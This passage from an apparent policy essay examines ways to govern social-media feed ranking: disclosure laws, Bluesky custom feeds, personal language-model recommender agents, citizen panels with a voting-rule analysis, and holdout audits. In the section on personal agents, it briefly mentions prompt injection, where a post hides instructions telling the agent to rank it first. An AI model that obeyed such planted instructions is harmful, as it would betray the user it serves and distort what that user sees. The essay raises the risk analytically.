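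Even if the law survives, the public may struggle to use the experiment descriptions it requires. A platform that runs 30,000 experiments a year, which is within the range that large platforms report, would publish about 80 descriptions a day. *Better Feeds* proposes requiring much less disclosure, which would be easier to read.

When Minnesota considered a duty to honour users' preferences in 2024, Robert Singleton of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warned that platforms would hide anything that might contradict a user's preference, creating a "bland or unvaried online experience" (Minnesota Legislature, *Commerce panel OKs bill proposing to ‘put some guardrails' on social media*, 2024). The model bill requires only "all reasonable steps", which should reduce this risk. But it also lets users sue for at least $5,000 per violation, so one mistake that affected 10,000 people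 could cost $50 million, and a cautious company might well over-block to avoid that.

### Custom feeds on Bluesky

A platform could also let third parties rank its posts and decide how much weight to give engagement and users' stated preferences. Researchers call these ranking services middleware because they operate between the platform and the user. A user might choose a feed from a newspaper, a civil rights group or a hobbyist, and could switch feeds without losing touch with friends.

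Bluesky has offered this since 2023 through "custom feeds", which anyone can create and anyone else can use. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected data on 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools.

Most custom feeds have a tiny audience. Of the roughly 49,000 with at least one like, half had three or fewer, and only 121 had more than 1,000. Likes are a rough measure, because Bluesky doesn't reveal who views a feed or pins it to their home screen. In an earlier count, *Bluesky* (2024) found that about 139,000 of 5 million users, or just under 3 percent, had liked any custom feed. That is similar to the share of users who use ranking controls elsewhere.

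Many of these feeds have no trade-off weight. Of the 24 creators, 23 used keywords to select posts, sometimes along with a list of approved accounts. A user who chooses a gardening feed is stating a preference, and the feed shows posts that mention gardening whether or not the user tends to click on them. This suits people who know what they want to read about, but it can't find posts they would love but didn't know to ask for. Shortly before Zhou and colleagues finished their paper, a personalised feed called "For You" became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky, so some users evidently want an independent feed that still learns about them.

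Feeds like that need data, and the platform has more of it. Bluesky's Discover feed can use clicks and views that outside developers couldn't see. Bluesky has begun to share such data, which one creator said made "real recommendation work" possible. But each new service that receives people's clicks could leak or misuse them. On a network with private posts, a user who handed over their feed would also be handing over their friends' posts without the friends' consent.

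Custom feeds are also hard to fund. Donations from about 150 people no longer cover the server costs of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds. The creator of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds earned only $2,000 to $3,000 from advertising in a year. Advertising gives feed creators some of the same incentives as platforms, though the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* points out that people can drop a feed with too many ads and stay on the network. That makes leaving a feed much easier than leaving Facebook because of its ranking.

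New gatekeepers have also appeared. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) found that one service, SkyFeed, hosted 86 percent of custom feeds that year. Its developer's choices therefore limited what most creators could build. Bluesky decides which feeds newcomers come across, and one creator complained that it still showed the same top feeds as two years earlier. Creators make the final decisions about what their feeds include, and they rarely hear from their users.

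Singh (2025), in *Social Media Through Middleware*, argues that power will become concentrated again unless the law makes platforms give every outside service the same access and bans them from offering their own recommenders. Equal access deals directly with the gap in data. The ban is harder to defend, because most people never choose a feed. Some organisation would have to assign them one, and it would then set the default weight for nearly everybody.

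### A personal agent

Users could also have their own software do the ranking. In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (2024), Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues propose a language model agent that would learn what a person wants by talking with them, then search for posts that match. They argue that such an agent would need much less surveillance than today's recommenders and would shift power from platforms to users.

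In principle, the user would then set the trade-off weight. They could tell the agent to ignore their clicks, or to count them only at weekends. But most instructions are vague, and the agent's developer would decide how it interprets them.

Lazar and colleagues acknowledge several technical problems, including the cost of computing and the difficulty of finding candidate posts. The cost depends mostly on how many posts the agent reads. An agent that reads 1,000 posts a day, each 150 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), would read about 55 million tokens a year. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost about $5.50. Reading ten million posts a day would cost 10,000 times as much, so someone else has to choose which 1,000 the agent reads. If the platform chooses them by predicted engagement, the agent can only rearrange that selection.

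A post could also contain hidden instructions for the agent to rank it first, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent with access to months of conversation about a person's worries, politics and health could reveal more about them than their clicks do. The agent's developer might have its own reasons to keep people using the agent, particularly if the developer sold advertising. A user could switch to another agent, but only if they could take their instructions with them.

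### Letting users choose as a group

Most people will keep the default weight, which is a good argument for letting users set it together. *Better Feeds* suggests that small groups of users could study how a recommender should serve people's long-term interests, and that platforms could apply the results to everyone.

Facebook once let all its users vote on its policies, though not on its ranking. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted on a set of changes that included ending such votes, and nearly nine in ten opposed the changes. Facebook had promised to be bound by the result only if 30 percent of its roughly one billion users took part. Fewer than 0.1 percent did, and Facebook adopted the changes.

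A randomly chosen panel avoids the problem of turnout. If 60 percent of users would want a higher weight after studying the question, a majority of a random panel of 200 would favor it more than 99 times in 100. In 2022 Meta and researchers at Stanford brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality, so large panels are feasible. But Meta picked the subject and decided what to do with the advice. No large platform appears to have let a panel set its ranking weights, so there is no evidence yet of how this would change a feed.

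The voting rule would affect whether panel members could gain by exaggerating. Suppose five members want trade-off weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.42, but the member who wants 0.6 could raise it to 0.5 by asking for 1 instead. The median (the middle value) would still be 0.3. If each member prefers weights closer to their own ideal, nobody can gain by exaggerating when the median decides, and the median would also beat any other weight in a head-to-head majority vote.

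This works for one weight, but not always for a choice between whole feeds. Suppose three people rank a calm feed, a funny feed and a newsy feed:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | calm | funny | newsy |
| Ben | funny | newsy | calm |
| Carla | newsy | calm | funny |

Suppose three people are choosing between a calm, a funny and a newsy feed. Two prefer calm to funny, two prefer funny to newsy, and two prefer newsy to calm. Whichever feed wins, a majority would have preferred another, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. A panel should therefore get a narrow question, such as which of five defaults to use, with sample feeds to compare, since few people have an opinion about a numerical setting such as 0.3.

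A panel is a reasonable way to choose a default weight, but it is a poor substitute for letting people change that default, because even a well-run panel can't find one weight that suits everybody.

### How outsiders could check

All these arrangements depend on someone being able to tell whether a platform is complying. *Better Feeds* relies mainly on holdout groups for this. Each year, a platform would freeze its recommender's design for some users for at least 12 months. It would then publish how those users compared with everyone else in retention, satisfaction and well-being, and an independent auditor would check the experiment.

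The auditor is needed because a platform could let the holdout group's feed decay. If engineers stopped retraining the feed's prediction models, the frozen feed would get steadily worse, and the company's new features would look very successful by comparison.

Even with an auditor, a holdout group shows only what has changed since the experiment began, not whether the feed was good to start with. If a platform gave engagement far too much weight in January and changed nothing all year, the two groups would be equally satisfied and the published results would look fine. Comparing the feed with one that follows stated preferences much more closely would reveal more about the trade-off.

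Holdouts also work much better for large platforms. Suppose the holdout group is 1 percent of users, and 1 percent of each group answers a survey. With a billion users, the comparison could reliably detect a difference in satisfaction of about 0.009 standard deviations. With a million users, the holdout group would supply only 100 answers, and the difference would have to be about 0.28 standard deviations to be reliably detected. The Knight-Georgetown Institute acknowledges that large holdouts are hard for small services, and reports that most platforms don't run any for longer than a business quarter.

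After the TikTok case, any rule that requires holdouts has to specify how it treats safety features. *Better Feeds* would let platforms give the holdout group any change that aims to prevent direct and immediate harm without raising engagement or revenue. TikTok's safeguard against runs of distressing videos would probably have qualified. But a safeguard might not qualify if it eventually raised watch time, as YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos did.

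An outsider can test a single control much more simply. Trattner suggests checking whether an excluded topic comes back before the agreed date, and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. The baseline matters because the supply of posts changes. In the week of a hurricane, disaster videos might rise from 10 to 30 percent of most people's feeds. If they rose only to 12 percent for someone who had asked for fewer, the control would be working even though that person saw more of them than the week before.

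The DSA's yearly audits could include such tests. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing a setting, a method that would miss an instruction whose effect wears off after two weeks.

### A request for fewer disaster videos

Suppose a man asks a video app on Monday for fewer disaster videos, and on Thursday he watches one about a flood to the end. The five decisions from the beginning could be divided like this:

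| Decision | Who takes it | What it means for him |
|---|---|---|
| Which signals enter | the platform, but the law requires it to use requests | watching still counts as a signal, but doesn't cancel his request |
| The default weight | a panel of users | it applies until he picks a strength |
| The range | the law sets how much the strongest setting must achieve, and he picks a point | he picks "far fewer" |
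| How long the instruction holds | he does | he picks three months |
| Who can check | auditors with test accounts, and he can too | the app lists his request and how it interpreted it |

On Monday, the flood video scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for fit with his request. A video about repairing a bicycle scores 0.6 for engagement and 0.7 for fit. With the panel's default weight of 0.3 on fit, the flood video ranks first, with a total of 0.93 to 0.81, so the default alone wouldn't give him what he asked for. When he picks "far fewer", the platform raises his weight to 0.6, and the bicycle video ranks first, with 1.02 to 0.96.

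On Thursday he watches the flood video, and the model raises its engagement score for similar videos to 1.0. The next flood video now outranks the bicycle video by 1.06 to 1.02, so his request has stopped working after three days even though the weight hasn't changed. Because he asked for three months, the platform has to restore the effect, but the law needn't specify how. The platform could raise his weight to 0.7, which puts the bicycle video back in front by 1.09 to 1.07, or it could leave out disaster videos when it learns from what he watches.

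He could have chosen a request that adapts to what he watches. He would then have agreed to the return of flood videos.

An auditor could test this by having two groups of accounts make the same request, then having only one group watch a disaster video. If disaster videos should stay at 5 percent of the feed, sampling about 430 recommendations from each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 10 percent. The auditor would have to decide independently what counts as a disaster video, because otherwise the platform could label flood videos "weather" and pass the test while still recommending them.
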